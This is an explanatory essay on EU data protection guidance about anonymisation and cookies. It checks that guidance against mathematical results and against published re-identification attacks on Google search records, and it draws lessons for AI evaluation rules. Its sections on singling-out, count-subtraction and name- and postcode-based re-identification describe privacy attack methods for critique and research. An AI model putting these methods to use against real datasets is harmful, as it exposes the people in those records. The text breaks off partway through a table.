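# What happened when data protection authorities issued technical guidance, and what AI regulators can learn

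## The law, the authorities and the three sets of guidance

A data protection authority is an independent public body that enforces data protection law. Every EU member state has at least one, such as the CNIL in France and UODO in Poland. These authorities investigate and fine organisations, and they also publish guidance on how they interpret the law and how to comply with it. Some of this guidance is highly technical. Since the 2000s, European authorities have advised on how to remove identities from a dataset (anonymisation), how to replace names with codes (pseudonymisation), and what a website must ask visitors before it stores a cookie, a small file that lets the site recognise their browser later.

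The authorities went into such detail because the law gives few technical specifics. The main law, the European Parliament and Council's *General Data Protection Regulation* (2016), or GDPR, has applied since May 2018 and replaced a directive of 1995. It covers nearly every organised use of information about people, from a dentist's patient files to a social network. It contains no list of approved algorithms, no minimum group size for statistics and no model of a lawful cookie banner. Its test for whether a dataset counts as anonymous is one paragraph long, while the guidance on that question runs to dozens of pages.

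### Who writes the guidance, and how

Under the GDPR, national authorities must act independently and may "neither seek nor take instructions from anybody". They can demand information from an organisation, enter its premises, order it to stop using data, and fine it. They must also make organisations aware of their obligations, and each can issue guidance for its own country.

The authorities work together on EU-wide guidance. Until May 2018 they did so in the Article 29 Working Party, an advisory body named after the article of the 1995 directive that created it. The European Data Protection Board (EDPB) then replaced it. The Board's members are the heads of the national authorities, one per member state, and the European Data Protection Supervisor, who oversees the EU's own institutions. The European Commission, the EU's executive, takes part without a vote, as do the authorities of Iceland,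 Liechtenstein and Norway.

The Board can take up a subject on its own initiative or at the Commission's request. Under the EDPB's *Rules of Procedure* (2022), one or more rapporteurs, normally national authorities, then write a text with an expert subgroup of staff from the authorities and the Board's secretariat. If the subgroup cannot reach consensus, a majority of those present can send the text to the plenary, the meeting of all members, with a description of the dissenting positions. The plenary also tries for consensus before it votes. Adopting the text takes a simple majority of all members entitled to vote, including those absent, and a tie defeats it. The Board may invite outside experts to attend, but the rules do not require it to.

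The Board adopts version 1.0 of a guideline, publishes it for public comment, and later adopts a final version, so a guideline that the Board has "adopted" may still be a draft. The GDPR requires consultation only "where appropriate", and the Board sets the period case by case. In spring 2026, for example, the Board formed a "sprint team" to finish its anonymisation guidelines by the summer, as Digital Watch reported in *EDPB adopts scientific research data guidelines and Europrivacy opinions*. The plenary adopted version 1.0 on 7 July, and the public had until 30 October to comment, according to the law firm Hunton in *EDPB Adopts Guidelines on Anonymous Data, Web Scraping and Blockchain*.

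### What legal weight it has

Guidelines do not bind companies or courts. A judge may read the law differently, and the Court of Justice of the European Union has the final say on EU law. Even so, Greenberg Traurig's *Developments in Data Protection Law New EDPB Guidelines and Opinions* describes the Board's documents as a significant influence on authorities and courts. A company that departs from a guideline may have to defend itself before one of the authorities that wrote it. For the most serious infringements, that authority can fine the company up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

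The Board also settles disputes between national authorities over cross-border cases, and the authorities must follow its decisions. On 10 February 2026, in a case brought by WhatsApp, the Court held that such decisions can be challenged in the EU courts, as Pingen reported in *CJEU Opens Door to Direct Challenges against EDPB Decisions* (2026).

Guidelines are much harder to challenge in court. The EU designed its system of remedies for binding acts, and the book chapter *Soft Law and Challenges to Access to Justice* examines how poorly that system fits non-binding official documents. In *Meta v EDPB and what really needs to change in the GDPR*, Barczentewicz, a critic of the Board, argues that national authorities often treat the non-binding texts as mandatory, which makes them "quasi-legislation without accountability". There is a real difficulty behind this criticism, because a company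 that quietly complies with a mistaken guideline never produces the case in which a court could correct it.

### Personal, pseudonymised and anonymous data

Personal data is any information relating to an identified or identifiable person. A location trace or an online identifier can be enough, even without a name. Pseudonymised data can be tied to a person only with additional information, which the holder keeps separately and protects. Data is anonymous if nobody can be identified from it by means reasonably likely to be used.

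| State | Patient | Born | Town | Diagnosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Personal | Maria Jansen | 14 March 1961 | Utrecht | Asthma |
| Personal | Tom Bakker | 2 June 1987 | Utrecht | Diabetes |
| Pseudonymised | P-417 | 1961 | Utrecht | Asthma |
| Pseudonymised | P-418 | 1987 | Utrecht | Diabetes |
| Anonymous | 9,600 patients together | – | – | Asthma 2,140; diabetes 1,310 |

The hospital needs a legal ground to hold the data in the two named rows. It must tell the patients what it does with their records, give them copies on request, keep the records secure and delete them when it no longer needs them. In the coded rows, the hospital has replaced names with codes, cut dates of birth to years, and locked away the list that matches codes to names. A thief would learn less from these rows, but the hospital has the same obligations because it can use the list to identify P-417.

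The GDPR does not apply to the last row, so data protection law allows the hospital to publish that count, sell it, keep it for ever and use it for any purpose without telling patients. Organisations thus have a strong motive to describe their data as anonymous. If the description is false and nobody checks, people cannot in practice use the rights they still have.

Combining people's records into totals does not guarantee anonymity either. Suppose the hospital splits its count by sex, year of birth and postcode. A neighbour who knows those facts about Maria, and knows that the hospital treated her, may be able to work out her diagnosis. The EDPB's *Guidelines 02/2026 on Anonymisation* (2026) give an example of this kind.

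### The "means reasonably likely to be used" test

Recital 26 of the European Union's GDPR, one of the numbered explanations that precede its articles, sets out the test that separates personal from anonymous data. The test considers "all the means reasonably likely to be used" to identify someone, whether by the organisation that holds the data or by another person. The recital gives one example, singling out, which means distinguishing one person in a dataset from everyone else, with or without a name. Whether a means is reasonably likely to be used depends on objective factors such as the cost and time of identification, the technology available and its likely development.

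In the 2016 case Breyer, the Court of Justice applied the equivalent test in the 1995 directive. German federal websites logged their visitors' IP addresses, the numbers computers use to reach each other on the internet. A website's operator could not tell whose address it had logged, but the visitor's internet provider could. As *Identifiability, as a Data Risk* (Stalla-Bourdillon, 2025) reconstructs the reasoning, the operator could go to the competent authority after an attack on its site, and the authority could obtain the name from the provider and bring criminal proceedings. That was a realistic route to a name, so the address could count as personal data even for the operator.

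The test does not require identification to be impossible. The Court reads it as excluding any means of identification that the law prohibits, or that would take so much time, money and labour that the risk is insignificant in reality. The EDPB cautions that a recipient's apparent lack of motive is weak evidence, because motives change and accidents happen. It adds that a contractual promise does not count as a legal prohibition, and that an organisation cannot always rely on people obeying the law if there is concrete evidence that they do not.

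The same rows can therefore be personal data for one holder and anonymous for another. If the hospital sends its coded rows to an independent research institute, their status for the institute depends on whether the institute itself can realistically trace them back to the names. The Court endorsed this relative view in September 2025 in EDPS v SRB. Anonymous data can also become personal again if a leak or a better matching technique makes identification realistic.

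These definitions follow the GDPR as enacted in 2016. On 19 November 2025 the Commission proposed amendments, including a change to the definition of personal data. In February 2026 the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments negotiate, was working from the *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026).

### The cookie rule

The rule on cookies comes from a separate law, the European Parliament and Council's *Directive on privacy and electronic communications* (2002), known as the ePrivacy Directive. Since a 2009 amendment, Article 5(3) has allowed a company to store information on a user's device, or read information already there, only if the user has consented after receiving "clear and comprehensive information" about the purposes. Consent is not needed if the sole purpose is to transmit a communication, or if the storage or access is strictly necessary for an online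 service the user has explicitly requested. An online shop may therefore remember the contents of a basket without asking, but it needs consent for an advertising cookie that tracks the visitor across other sites.

Article 5(3) covers any information on any "terminal equipment", whether or not it is personal data. The article does not contain the word "cookie", and its wording also covers phone apps and other tracking methods. Because the law is a directive, each member state wrote the rule into its own statutes and chose who would enforce it, which in some countries was a telecoms regulator.

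The ePrivacy Directive takes its definition of consent from general data protection law, which since 2018 has been the GDPR. Consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must express it by a statement or a clear affirmative action. It is not freely given if the person has no genuine choice or cannot refuse without detriment. Recital 32 says that silence, pre-ticked boxes and inactivity do not count as consent. The organisation must be able to prove that the person consented, and withdrawing consent must be as easy as giving it.

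Under the law, a visitor who ignores a cookie banner and keeps scrolling has clearly not agreed to anything. But the law does not specify whether a reject option, meaning a button or link that refuses all non-essential cookies, must appear next to the "accept" button, or whether the two must look alike. The legislators left those questions to the authorities and ultimately to the courts.

### The main documents

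The central text on anonymisation is the Working Party's Opinion 05/2014, which assessed the common techniques and set what the lawyers van Quathem and Cooper called a very high standard. The EDPB drafted Guidelines 02/2026 to update it. The main text on pseudonymisation is the EDPB's Guidelines 01/2025. The guidance on cookies is spread across more texts, including the Working Party's Opinion 04/2012 on cookies that need no consent and its 2013 working document on obtaining consent, the EDPB's Guidelines 05/2020 on consent and 2/2023 on the technical scope of Article 5(3), and national texts such as the CNIL's guidelines and recommendation of 2020.

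### Sound, followed, current

Three questions apply to each set of guidance. The first is whether it is sound, meaning consistent with what is mathematically and empirically known. For example, when authorities write that a technique prevents singling out, a proof or an experiment can show whether they are right. Soundness is separate from whether the authorities read the law correctly, since a court may reject their legal view without contradicting their technical statements.

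Guidance counts as followed if its effects are visible in the datasets that organisations release or the banners that website visitors see. An organisation's assurance that it complies is weak evidence. A change in the recommended direction does not prove that the guidance caused it, because a website may add a reject option in response to a guideline, a fine, or a change in its banner supplier's default settings.

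Guidance is current if new technology, case law or evidence has not made it out of date. Currency is easily confused with soundness. A guideline that was correct when the authorities adopted it can go out of date because browsers change or a court decides a new case, whereas a mathematical error is a fault from the day of publication, even if nobody finds it for ten years.

### AI evaluations

An AI evaluation is a structured test of what an AI model can do, how it behaves or how well its safeguards hold. Testers may give a model a series of hacking tasks and count how many it completes, or send it thousands of requests it should refuse. Regulators now write guidance on these tests for much the same reason that data protection authorities wrote guidance on anonymisation. In both cases, legislators imposed a duty but did not specify how to meet it. The EU's AI Act of 2024 requires developers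 of general-purpose models with "systemic risk", broadly the most capable ones, to evaluate them using protocols that reflect the state of the art, but it does not specify the protocols.

Data protection and AI regulation already overlap on one question, whether an AI model trained on personal data can be anonymous. In its Opinion 28/2024, the EDPB accepted that it can be if certain conditions hold, as Stalla-Bourdillon explains. In the 2026 draft, the EDPB points to attacks that extract training data from supposedly anonymous models. A developer or an authority can find out whether a given model withstands these attacks only by testing it.

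## Checking the anonymisation guidance against mathematical results

European advice on anonymisation is still based on three questions from the Article 29 Working Party's *Opinion 05/2014 on Anonymisation Techniques* (2014). Can someone single out a person by isolating their records? Can someone link two records about the same person, in one dataset or across two? Can someone infer a fact about a person, with significant probability, from other facts in the data? The Working Party reasoned that if all three answers are no, the data will withstand the re-identification methods anyone is reasonably likely to try.

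The opinion includes a table rating the common techniques against each risk. These are the ratings for six of them, where "Yes" means the risk remains.

| Technique | Singling out | Linkability | Inference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Aggregation or k-anonymity | No | Yes | Yes |
| Differential privacy | May not | May not | May not |
| L-diversity | No | Yes | May not |
| Noise addition | Yes | May not | May not |
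| Hashing or tokenisation | Yes | Yes | May not |
| Pseudonymisation | Yes | Yes | Yes |

"May not" means the risk may be gone if the organisation applies the technique well. Only k-anonymity and its close relative l-diversity received a plain "No" for any risk.

The bottom row of the table was sound, and it addressed a common mistake. The Working Party observed that organisations often took data to be anonymous once they had replaced the names with codes. It explained why this fails even when the code comes from a hash function, a calculation that turns any input into a fixed-length string and that nobody can run backwards. If the input is a nine-digit identity number, there are only a billion possibilities, so an attacker can hash them all and look up the matches. Pseudonymised data therefore stays personal. (The table is less consistent than the text here, because it gives hashing and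 tokenisation a milder rating for inference than pseudonymisation, although both are methods of pseudonymisation.) The Working Party also warned against a "release and forget" approach and advised organisations to look for new risks regularly, because re-identification research keeps advancing.

### How k-anonymity works

An organisation that uses k-anonymity starts with the quasi-identifiers, which are the columns an outsider might already know, such as year of birth, sex and postcode. It makes these values coarser, or blanks them out, until every record has the same values in those columns as at least k − 1 others. The record of a woman born in 1972 who lives in postcode 91015 might be changed to show a birth year between 1970 and 1975 and a postcode between 91010 and 91019, with her sex left blank. Someone who knows her age and address then finds at least k records that could be hers.

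The Working Party recognised that k-anonymity can still reveal a person's diagnosis. In its sample table, every man born in 1964 had had a heart attack, so anyone who knows that a certain man born that year is in the table learns his diagnosis without finding his row. L-diversity addresses this by requiring several different diagnoses within each group, and t-closeness by requiring the mix in each group to resemble the mix in the whole table. But the Working Party expressed no such doubts about singling out, writing that because k people share the same values, "it should be no longer possible to single out an individual" in the group.

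### What a blind guess achieves

The computer scientists Cohen and Nissim (2020) tested that sentence mathematically in *Towards formalizing the GDPR's notion of singling out*. They define isolating a person as giving a description that fits exactly one person in the original dataset. The description need not include a name and can be any test with a yes or no answer.

It would be natural to say that a release is safe if nobody can use it to isolate anyone. No release can meet that standard, because a person who has seen no data at all can isolate someone by luck. Suppose a dataset holds n people, and a guessed description fits each of them, independently, with probability w. The chance that it fits one particular person and none of the others is w·(1−w)^(n−1). Any of the n people could be that one, so the chance of isolating somebody is

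n·w·(1−w)^(n−1)

Among 365 people chosen at random, the guess "born on 15 March" has about a 37% chance of matching exactly one person. Here n is 365 and w is about 1/365, so the formula gives 365 × 1/365 × (364/365)^364. The guess would do just as well if the organisation had published nothing, so its success doesn't show that the anonymisation failed. In a later article for lawyers, Altman, Cohen and colleagues (2021) conclude that any theory of singling out based on current regulatory guidance has to accept some baseline risk of this kind.

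A blind guess is most likely to succeed when the description fits about one person in n, and its chance falls sharply for rarer descriptions. If the description fits one person in a million, the formula gives 365 × 0.000001, or roughly 0.04%. Cohen and Nissim imagine an attacker who describes a vegan, Dutch-speaking concert pianist born on 15 March, and who isolates someone with descriptions like this 10% of the time. The birthday guess succeeds more often, but nobody could reach 10% with descriptions this rare without learning something from the release.

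They therefore compare an attacker's success with that of a blind guesser who must use equally rare descriptions. They call a release secure if no attacker does noticeably better than that guesser. A flat 37% threshold would be far too lenient, because a hospital could publish one patient's full record one time in three and still pass. Rare descriptions are also the dangerous ones, because a description that fits one person in a billion probably fits nobody else in the country and can help an attacker find the same person in other data.

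### The attack on k-anonymity

Suppose a hospital publishes a table with twenty columns and k set to 5. One group of five identical rows describes women born between 1960 and 1964, in postcodes starting with 35, with asthma, a penicillin allergy, two hospital stays in 2019, and so on. The hospital has kept these values as precise as this setting allows, because a vaguer table would be of little use to researchers. This description is therefore already very rare, and only five people in the dataset fit it.

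The attacker now has to separate one of the five women from the other four, and can do so by guessing. Suppose the attacker adds "and born in 1961" to the description, and each woman fits that with probability 1/5. The baseline formula, with 5 in place of 365, then gives the chance that exactly one of them fits as 5 × 1/5 × (4/5)^4, or about 41%. A guesser without the table would almost never succeed with the combined description, which is even rarer than the published row. A larger k barely helps as long as the published rows stay rare. With k at 50, the attacker still succeeds about 37% of the time.

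Cohen and Nissim proved that an attacker can generally isolate someone at close to these rates, whatever k the organisation picks and however it reaches k-anonymity. The proof assumes that the records are independent draws from a sufficiently varied population and that the method tends to leave rare descriptions in the table. The attacker needs no background knowledge about the people in the data. The result also covers l-diversity and t-closeness, so it applies to every method marked "No" in the singling-out column.

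The theorem's attack gains nothing when a table contains no rare descriptions, which may be the case if it has three very broad columns. Even when the attack works, the attacker does not learn a name and cannot tell which guesses were correct. A defender of the 2014 opinion could also object that singling out should refer to the rows the organisation publishes, which are constructed so that at least k are always alike, while the proof applies descriptions to the original records.

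I find the reply to that objection convincing on the technical point. A definition tied to published rows can't be applied to statistics or artificial data, which have no rows for real people. And if "singling out" just means whatever k-anonymity prevents, then a rating that says k-anonymity prevents it is uninformative. Cohen and Nissim add that, as far as they know, no mathematical analysis supported the ratings.

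The legal consequence is less certain. The review *Anonymization* points out that the mathematics concerns the procedure that produces a release, whereas the legal test concerns a particular dataset and its context. The theorem therefore does not make any given table personal data, though it does show that the unqualified "No" was wrong as advice to an organisation choosing a technique.

### Why totals can fail too

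The 2014 table puts aggregation in the same row as k-anonymity, and its "No" to whether singling out is still a risk is no more reliable for aggregation. A single exact count is secure against singling out as Cohen and Nissim define it, but a series of counts from the same data may not be.

An attacker can begin with a question that fits about one person in n, where n is the number of people in the dataset. Such a question isolates somebody 37% of the time. The attacker then asks how many people fit that first question and also smoke, how many fit it and also have diabetes, and so on for other traits. If the first question isolated someone, every answer is 0 or 1, and together the answers reveal that person's record. If each trait splits the population in half, thirty answers produce a description that fits about one person in a billion. Refusing to publish small counts does not prevent this,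 because the attacker can include a large group in every question and subtract its count afterwards.

The Working Party's annex describes a subtraction attack, in which an attacker asks how many people have some attribute, asks again with a subgroup left out, and takes the difference. The Working Party did not account for this attack in its ratings table.

### How differential privacy works

Differential privacy limits how much any one person can affect what an organisation publishes. Suppose the hospital wants to publish its number of asthma patients. It adds random noise to the true count, so that nobody can tell a database that includes Maria Jansen from one that does not. In formal terms, take any two datasets x and x′ that differ in one person's data, and any set S of possible outputs of the procedure M. The procedure is differentially private if

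Pr[M(x) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[M(x′) ∈ S] + δ

The organisation chooses ε, and a smaller value gives stronger protection. The second number, δ, allows for a tiny probability of failure and can be zero. With ε at 0.1, no output can become more than about 10.5% more likely because of Maria's record. For a simple count, this typically means adding random noise of about ten in either direction. An error of ten hardly matters in a count of 2,140, but it would hide a count of three, which is the kind of count that exposes people.

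Cohen and Nissim proved that a differentially private release prevents singling out. Their proof uses the link between singling out and overfitting, which is when a pattern holds in a sample but not in the population it came from. A rare description that isolates someone is a case of overfitting, because it fits one person in 365 in the dataset but, say, only one in a million in the population. A description based on a differentially private output cannot, on average, fit the dataset much better than it fits the population. For rare descriptions, the attacker's chance of success is at most about e^ε times the blind guesser's. If ε is 1, the attacker's chance in the earlier example is at most about 0.1%, compared with 0.04% for the blind guesser.

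That bound depends heavily on ε. When ε is 10, e^ε is about 22,000 and the bound in the same example exceeds 100%, so it provides no guarantee. A rating for "differential privacy" without a value of ε therefore cannot be very informative, and the cautious "May not" is defensible if it is read as a rating for an unspecified ε. The Working Party declined to recommend parameters, on the ground that each dataset needs its own assessment. It was right to warn that answers to successive questions add up and that organisations should track the accumulated privacy loss. But the table's comparison of techniques was harmful, because a reader relying on it would have chosen k-anonymity to prevent singling out, while the proofs support choosing differential privacy.

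The proofs do not show that differential privacy is the only acceptable method, since releasing a single exact count also prevents singling out and is not differentially private. They also do not establish that differential privacy meets the legal standard for anonymity. Cohen and Nissim say that their test should be used to disqualify techniques, and never on its own to approve one. The longer preliminary version, *Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (Cohen and Nissim, 2019), gives one reason, which is that linkage and inference are separate ways for privacy to fail, so preventing singling out may not be enough.

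### From descriptions to names

The 2020 attack produces descriptions rather than names, but Cohen (2022), in *Attacks on Deidentification's Defenses*, identified people by name in a real dataset. The online course provider edX had published a k-anonymised dataset about its students, which it presented as compliant with the US law on educational records. Cohen used LinkedIn, where people list the courses they have completed, to re-identify three students, and showed that thousands more were potentially vulnerable, even though experts had prepared the dataset under strict privacy rules. According to UChicago News' *Common deidentification methods don't fully protect data privacy, study finds*, edX changed its data protections after learning of the flaw.

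In the same paper, Cohen showed that k-anonymity may offer no protection even if the organisation treats every column as a quasi-identifier. A poor choice of quasi-identifiers therefore does not explain every failure, although supporters of the technique tend to blame it, as the Working Party did when it listed "missing some quasi-identifiers" among the common mistakes. The proof covers methods that coarsen values in fixed steps (town, region, country) and go no further than k requires. An attacker can partly undo the coarsening by ruling out any original values for which the method would have stopped earlier.

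### The complaint that the opinion was too strict

Practitioners criticised the opinion from the opposite direction. In *A critical appraisal of the Article 29 Working Party Opinion 05/2014*, El Emam and Álvarez (2015) asked whether the opinion's recommendations matched best practice among professionals who protect published data, and whether organisations could carry them out. They found that it clarified some topics but did not advance understanding of other critical ones.

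One practical problem was the opinion's rule on original records. If an organisation keeps its original records of individual events and shares an extract without names, the extract remains personal data "for any party". A hospital cannot delete its patient files to share a research extract, so under this rule almost no extract of individual records could ever be anonymous. The rule is also hard to reconcile with the relative view that the Court of Justice later endorsed in EDPS v SRB.

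The Working Party was also unclear about risk. It wanted anonymisation to be as permanent as erasure, but elsewhere accepted that every technique leaves some residual risk. It told organisations whose data failed one of the three criteria to evaluate the risk thoroughly, but did not say how much risk was acceptable. It also conceded that there was no mature metric for the effort re-identification would take.

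The inference criterion was stricter still. Under the opinion, an effective solution prevents all parties from "inferring any information" in the dataset. Taken literally, that rules out any useful statistic. For example, a study that finds more lung cancer among smokers lets readers infer something about every smoker, including those who never took part. In *Bridging Policy, Regulation and Practice*, Hu, Stalla-Bourdillon and colleagues (2017) tried to interpret the opinion consistently with the GDPR by adding "contextual controls" to the techniques that alter the data itself.

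So the opinion was too lenient about k-anonymity and too strict about almost everything else. Both faults arose because the Working Party judged each technique in general, even though the risk depends on the particular release, the settings the organisation chose and who will hold the data.

### The technical test in the 2026 draft

In Guidelines 02/2026, the EDPB kept the three questions but turned them into conditions for a particular dataset.

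A dataset meets the first criterion, No Record Isolation, if no combination of values is unique to one person. PPC Land's *EDPB replaces 2014 anonymity test with 3-part framework for ad data* describes the guidelines' example of five patient records with sex, date of birth, postcode and diagnosis, in which every combination is unique.

According to William Fry's *The EDPB's Anonymisation Standard*, the second, No Linkage, holds if nobody can link a record, with certainty or high likelihood, to a record of the same person in another dataset. The EDPB expects an opinion survey to pass if it asks for no demographic details. The EDPB is wary of relying on noise here, because judging whether the inaccuracies are large enough to prevent a match is hard.

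No Inference holds if nobody can draw a specific and meaningful inference from the data. An inference is specific if it concerns one identifiable person. It is meaningful if it is also liable to affect that person's rights and interests and depends on the data rather than on general knowledge. For example, a bank may learn from old loan records that people with certain characteristics tend to default, and turn down a new applicant who fits the pattern. The applicant was never in the records, so this inference does not make the records fail No Inference.

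Data that meets all three conditions can safely count as anonymous. If it fails one, it needs further analysis but is not automatically personal.

An organisation can apply the conditions in two ways. Under the contextual approach, it assesses what each party that might obtain the data could realistically do with it. This follows the legal test most closely, but the organisation may overlook someone's capabilities and wrongly conclude that the data is anonymous. Under the simplified approach, it ignores the differences between parties and asks whether anyone could identify a person by any route. This may lead it to treat anonymous data as personal. The EDPB suggests starting with the simplified approach and turning to the contextual one if a possible attack emerges. It adds that outsiders cannot cite a failure under the simplified approach as proof that an organisation is processing personal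 data.

### Comparing outputs with and without one person

For the inference condition, an organisation has to find out whether an inference about someone depends on that person's data. It can trace the reasoning with a simple table, but often cannot with an opaque system such as an AI model. For such cases, paragraph 71(b) of the draft offers an experiment, which a footnote sets out in symbols.

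The organisation copies the original dataset, D, and removes everything about one person, whom the EDPB calls John Smith, to make D′. It runs the same anonymisation process, A, on both datasets, then tries to infer the same fact about Smith from each output, A(D) and A(D′). If the inference succeeds with A(D′), it must come from data about people who resemble Smith, such as his neighbours, because D′ contains nothing about him. If the inference works equally well from both outputs, it reflects the population at large. If it works only from A(D), that output contains information about Smith himself.

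Differential privacy rests on the same comparison, but it proves a bound on the effect of every possible person on every possible output. The EDPB's version checks one person and one inference at a time, and the organisation has to choose which ones to try. It also sets no equivalent of ε. A neighbouring footnote refers to conclusions that differ "significantly" but gives no figure. If the process involves randomness, the organisation would have to run it many times on each dataset to separate a real difference from chance. Even so, the test is a large advance on the 2014 guidance, because an organisation can fail it.

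### Repaired and unrepaired faults

The EDPB corrected the two strictest parts of the old opinion. An organisation may now keep its original records and still produce data that is anonymous for someone else, and inferences about people in general no longer count against anonymity. The EDPB also corrected the old opinion's overly optimistic treatment of totals. In one of its examples, a company reports that its engineers earn €550,000 in total. An internal report shows that there are six engineers and that the five in one team earn €480,000 in total. Anyone with both reports can work out that the sixth earns €70,000.

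The draft only partly fixes the problem with k-anonymity. It calls for tests of a particular dataset rather than declaring a technique safe by name. But by the wording of No Record Isolation, a table passes if every full row appears at least twice, which is k-anonymity with k = 2 applied to all columns. Many published k-anonymous tables would fail because they group people only by the quasi-identifiers and leave the other columns precise enough to make rows unique. A table with every column grouped would pass, even though Cohen and Nissim's attack works on such tables.

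The other two conditions might catch the problem, but that is not certain. The EDPB says an attack must give someone enough confidence to treat a person differently. In its example, an attacker infers the salaries of a large staff, gets one right and cannot tell which, so the dataset passes. On that reasoning, an organisation could argue that a 41% chance of isolating an unknown patient does not matter either. Whether it matters depends on what the attacker can do next, and the edX case shows that an attacker can sometimes go on to name the person.

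Commentators on the July 2026 draft have concentrated on its vagueness. Inside Privacy's *EDPB Publishes Draft Guidelines on Anonymisation* interprets the warning about contextual assessments as continued caution towards findings of anonymity, and notes that the simplified approach may be overly restrictive. In *Anonymisation After SRB*, the newsletter writer digidata welcomes the principle that a unique record is not automatically personal data, but complains in *Context Is Not a Loophole* that the draft leaves too much operational uncertainty. The text supports this complaint, since it gives no numbers for its decisive terms, "sufficiently close", "sufficiently high confidence" and "insignificant".

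According to a footnote in the new guidelines, an organisation that assessed a dataset as anonymous under the 2014 opinion, before the guidelines appeared, is "not expected to conduct a new assessment", although the EDPB calls periodic reassessment good practice. A table that an organisation cleared because of the mistaken "No" for k-anonymity can therefore stay in circulation without a new check.

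## Attacks on data anonymised to a regulator's specification

A proof can show that an anonymisation technique fails in principle, but researchers have to attack real records to learn how many people an attacker would find in them. Data protection guidance is hard to test this way because it leaves most choices to the organisation, so a successful attack may show only that the organisation chose badly. Two other EU bodies have issued more exact instructions. In July 2026 the European Commission told Google, step by step, how to anonymise search records before sharing them with rivals. The European Medicines Agency, which assesses new drugs, set a numerical limit on the risk of re-identification in the clinical reports it publishes.

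Neither body is a data protection authority, and the Commission's rules, unlike guidance, are binding. The cases are still relevant to the guidance because the rule-makers also had to turn the legal idea of anonymity into instructions. PPC Land reported that the Commission met the EDPB four times about the rules and received written comments from it. Both teams that later attacked Google's records judged them against the EDPB's 2026 draft.

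### The rules for Google's search records

The Digital Markets Act, a 2022 EU law on the largest online platforms, requires Google to give competing search engines data on what people search for, which results they see and what they click. Google must first anonymise any personal data in it. This is difficult because people reveal a lot in their searches. In 2006 the internet company AOL released about 20 million queries with a code in place of each username, and journalists identified one woman from her searches.

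Google first offered rivals a dataset built on k-anonymity. It included a query only if at least 30 signed-in users worldwide had typed exactly the same text in the previous 13 months, and it set a further threshold of five users for the figures on each search result. This removed 90% to 100% of distinct queries. Only one company took a licence, and it acquired only a small sample. In May 2026 Google proposed replacing rare queries with the most similar common ones. The Commission rejected that too. In one of its examples, "bus from dundrum to red cow" became "dundrum to red cow", so a search engine could no longer tell that the person wanted a bus.

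The Commission's decision of 16 July 2026 applies the popularity test to the parts of a query instead of the whole:

1. Google removes account names, IP addresses, device identifiers and the time of day, but keeps the date.
2. It deletes a query unless every part of it is on an allow list. A word joins the list for five years if more than 50 signed-in users searched for it within 13 months. Detection software is supposed to treat a full name, address or phone number as one part, so "John Doe" would need 50 users of its own.
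3. It deletes queries longer than 95% of the distinct queries typed in the same language in 2025. For English, the limit is 58 characters.
4. It keeps the user's region, language and type of device only if at least 1,000 signed-in users shared that combination on that day. Otherwise it replaces the region with the country, and it deletes the record if the group is still too small.

Google may also link up to three related queries by the same person. Recipients must keep the data separate from their other data, must not try to identify anyone, and must pass an independent audit before getting access and regularly afterwards.

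The Commission chose this design because it removes only 10% to 20% of distinct queries. Rare queries are the most valuable to small search engines because they seldom see them. According to the European Commission's *Alphabet specification proceedings*, named after Google's parent company, the contracts and audits reduce the risk left by the technical steps to "an insignificant level". The Commission would consider the technical steps inadequate if an attacker could probably find a chosen person's records, or the person behind a random record, with high certainty, or if an attacker could identify many people by fairly simple methods. It gave no figures for "probably" or "many".

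### Searching for people who type their own names

In November 2026, two teams published attacks on records that Google had prepared according to these rules. *Anonymous in Name Only* (Sánchez, Manzanares-Salor and Domingo-Ferrer, 2026) examined every record from Ireland and Spain between March and August 2026, including 4.87 billion from Ireland.

They began with a weakness in the allow list. It checks each part of a query separately, so a query made up of common words can still be unique. About 44% of the Irish records were unique once the team combined the wording with the date, region, language and device.

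The list also depends on software that often fails to recognise a name or address. If the software misses a full name, the rules test the first name and surname as separate words, and each is usually common enough to pass. The team therefore searched the Spanish data for the equivalents of "my name" and found 421,314 records. They used Google's Gemini model to rank the records by how rare the names were, then looked up the top 100 by hand. They matched around a dozen to real people, using sources such as LinkedIn and public registers and checking that the region matched. One man had given his full name and asked whether he had anxiety. In a narrower search for people asking about numerology, the team matched five of the 15 highest-ranked records to real people.

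The protection of Irish postcodes failed in a similar way. Each postcode identifies a single property and has two short groups of characters, which could pass the anonymisation rules separately. When people search for directions from one postcode to another, the starting point is often their home. One such home was also the registered address of a family firm, and the team found the owner's name in an online register. Seven queries then showed where he had asked to go, and on which days. All these experiments cost less than $50 in total.

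Another of their examples is weaker. The team inferred that a single traveller had probably typed the roughly 50 unique Icelandic queries in the Irish data for March, because they all fell on one day. But under the fourth rule, Icelandic records could appear only on a day when at least 1,000 signed-in users in Ireland had apparently searched in Icelandic, so the queries may share a date only because the number of such users reached 1,000 once that month.

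Sánchez and colleagues conclude that the data fails all three of the EDPB's criteria, No Record Isolation, No Linkage and No Inference. The 44% figure does not establish this on its own, because under the draft a unique record only calls for further analysis. The people the team named are much stronger evidence, but the team confirmed them from public sources, so a matched record could belong to a namesake with no online presence. That is unlikely for a rare Spanish name with two surnames in the right province, but much more likely for a common one.

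### Searching for 98,501 named people

The second team started from people instead of records. In *A Critical Appraisal and Motivated Intruder Test of A Search Dataset Anonymised*, d'Entremont, Pilgram and colleagues (2026) used public sources to collect the names of 98,501 people in six countries, many of them conference speakers or authors. For each person, the team noted details such as employer, home town, languages and travel dates. A speaker from a small town who attends a congress abroad may look up the opening hours of their home-town library, which few other people in the host city would do.

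Gemini compared these profiles with the records, and the team submitted 1,972 suspected matches to Google. Google checked them against the names on its accounts and returned only totals. In 93 cases, at least one record belonged to the person named. Another 1,118 matches were wrong, and Google could not confirm or rule out the other 761, for instance because the searcher had not signed in. The 93 people are 0.094% of those targeted. Identifying each of them took about three hours of work, or €105 at average EU labour costs, excluding Google's checks and the cost of running Gemini. The team concluded that this cost was too low to deter anyone.

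An attacker without access to Google's accounts could not have told the 93 correct matches from the wrong ones. Even after the team removed doubtful matches by hand, only 11.3% of the submitted matches that Google could confirm or reject were correct. A typical correct match also revealed very little, because the median number of correctly matched search fragments was one.

### Where the 0.47% threshold comes from

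D'Entremont and colleagues judged 0.094% to be insignificant because it was below a limit of 0.47%, which they had worked out before the attack.

| Step | Resulting limit |
|---|---|
| Strictest precedent for sensitive data that is not public | 5% |
| Multiply by 0.207, because errors and unverifiable matches hide most successes from a test | 1% |
| Allow for a 30% chance of a deliberate attack and a 12.6% chance of a data breach | 2.35% |
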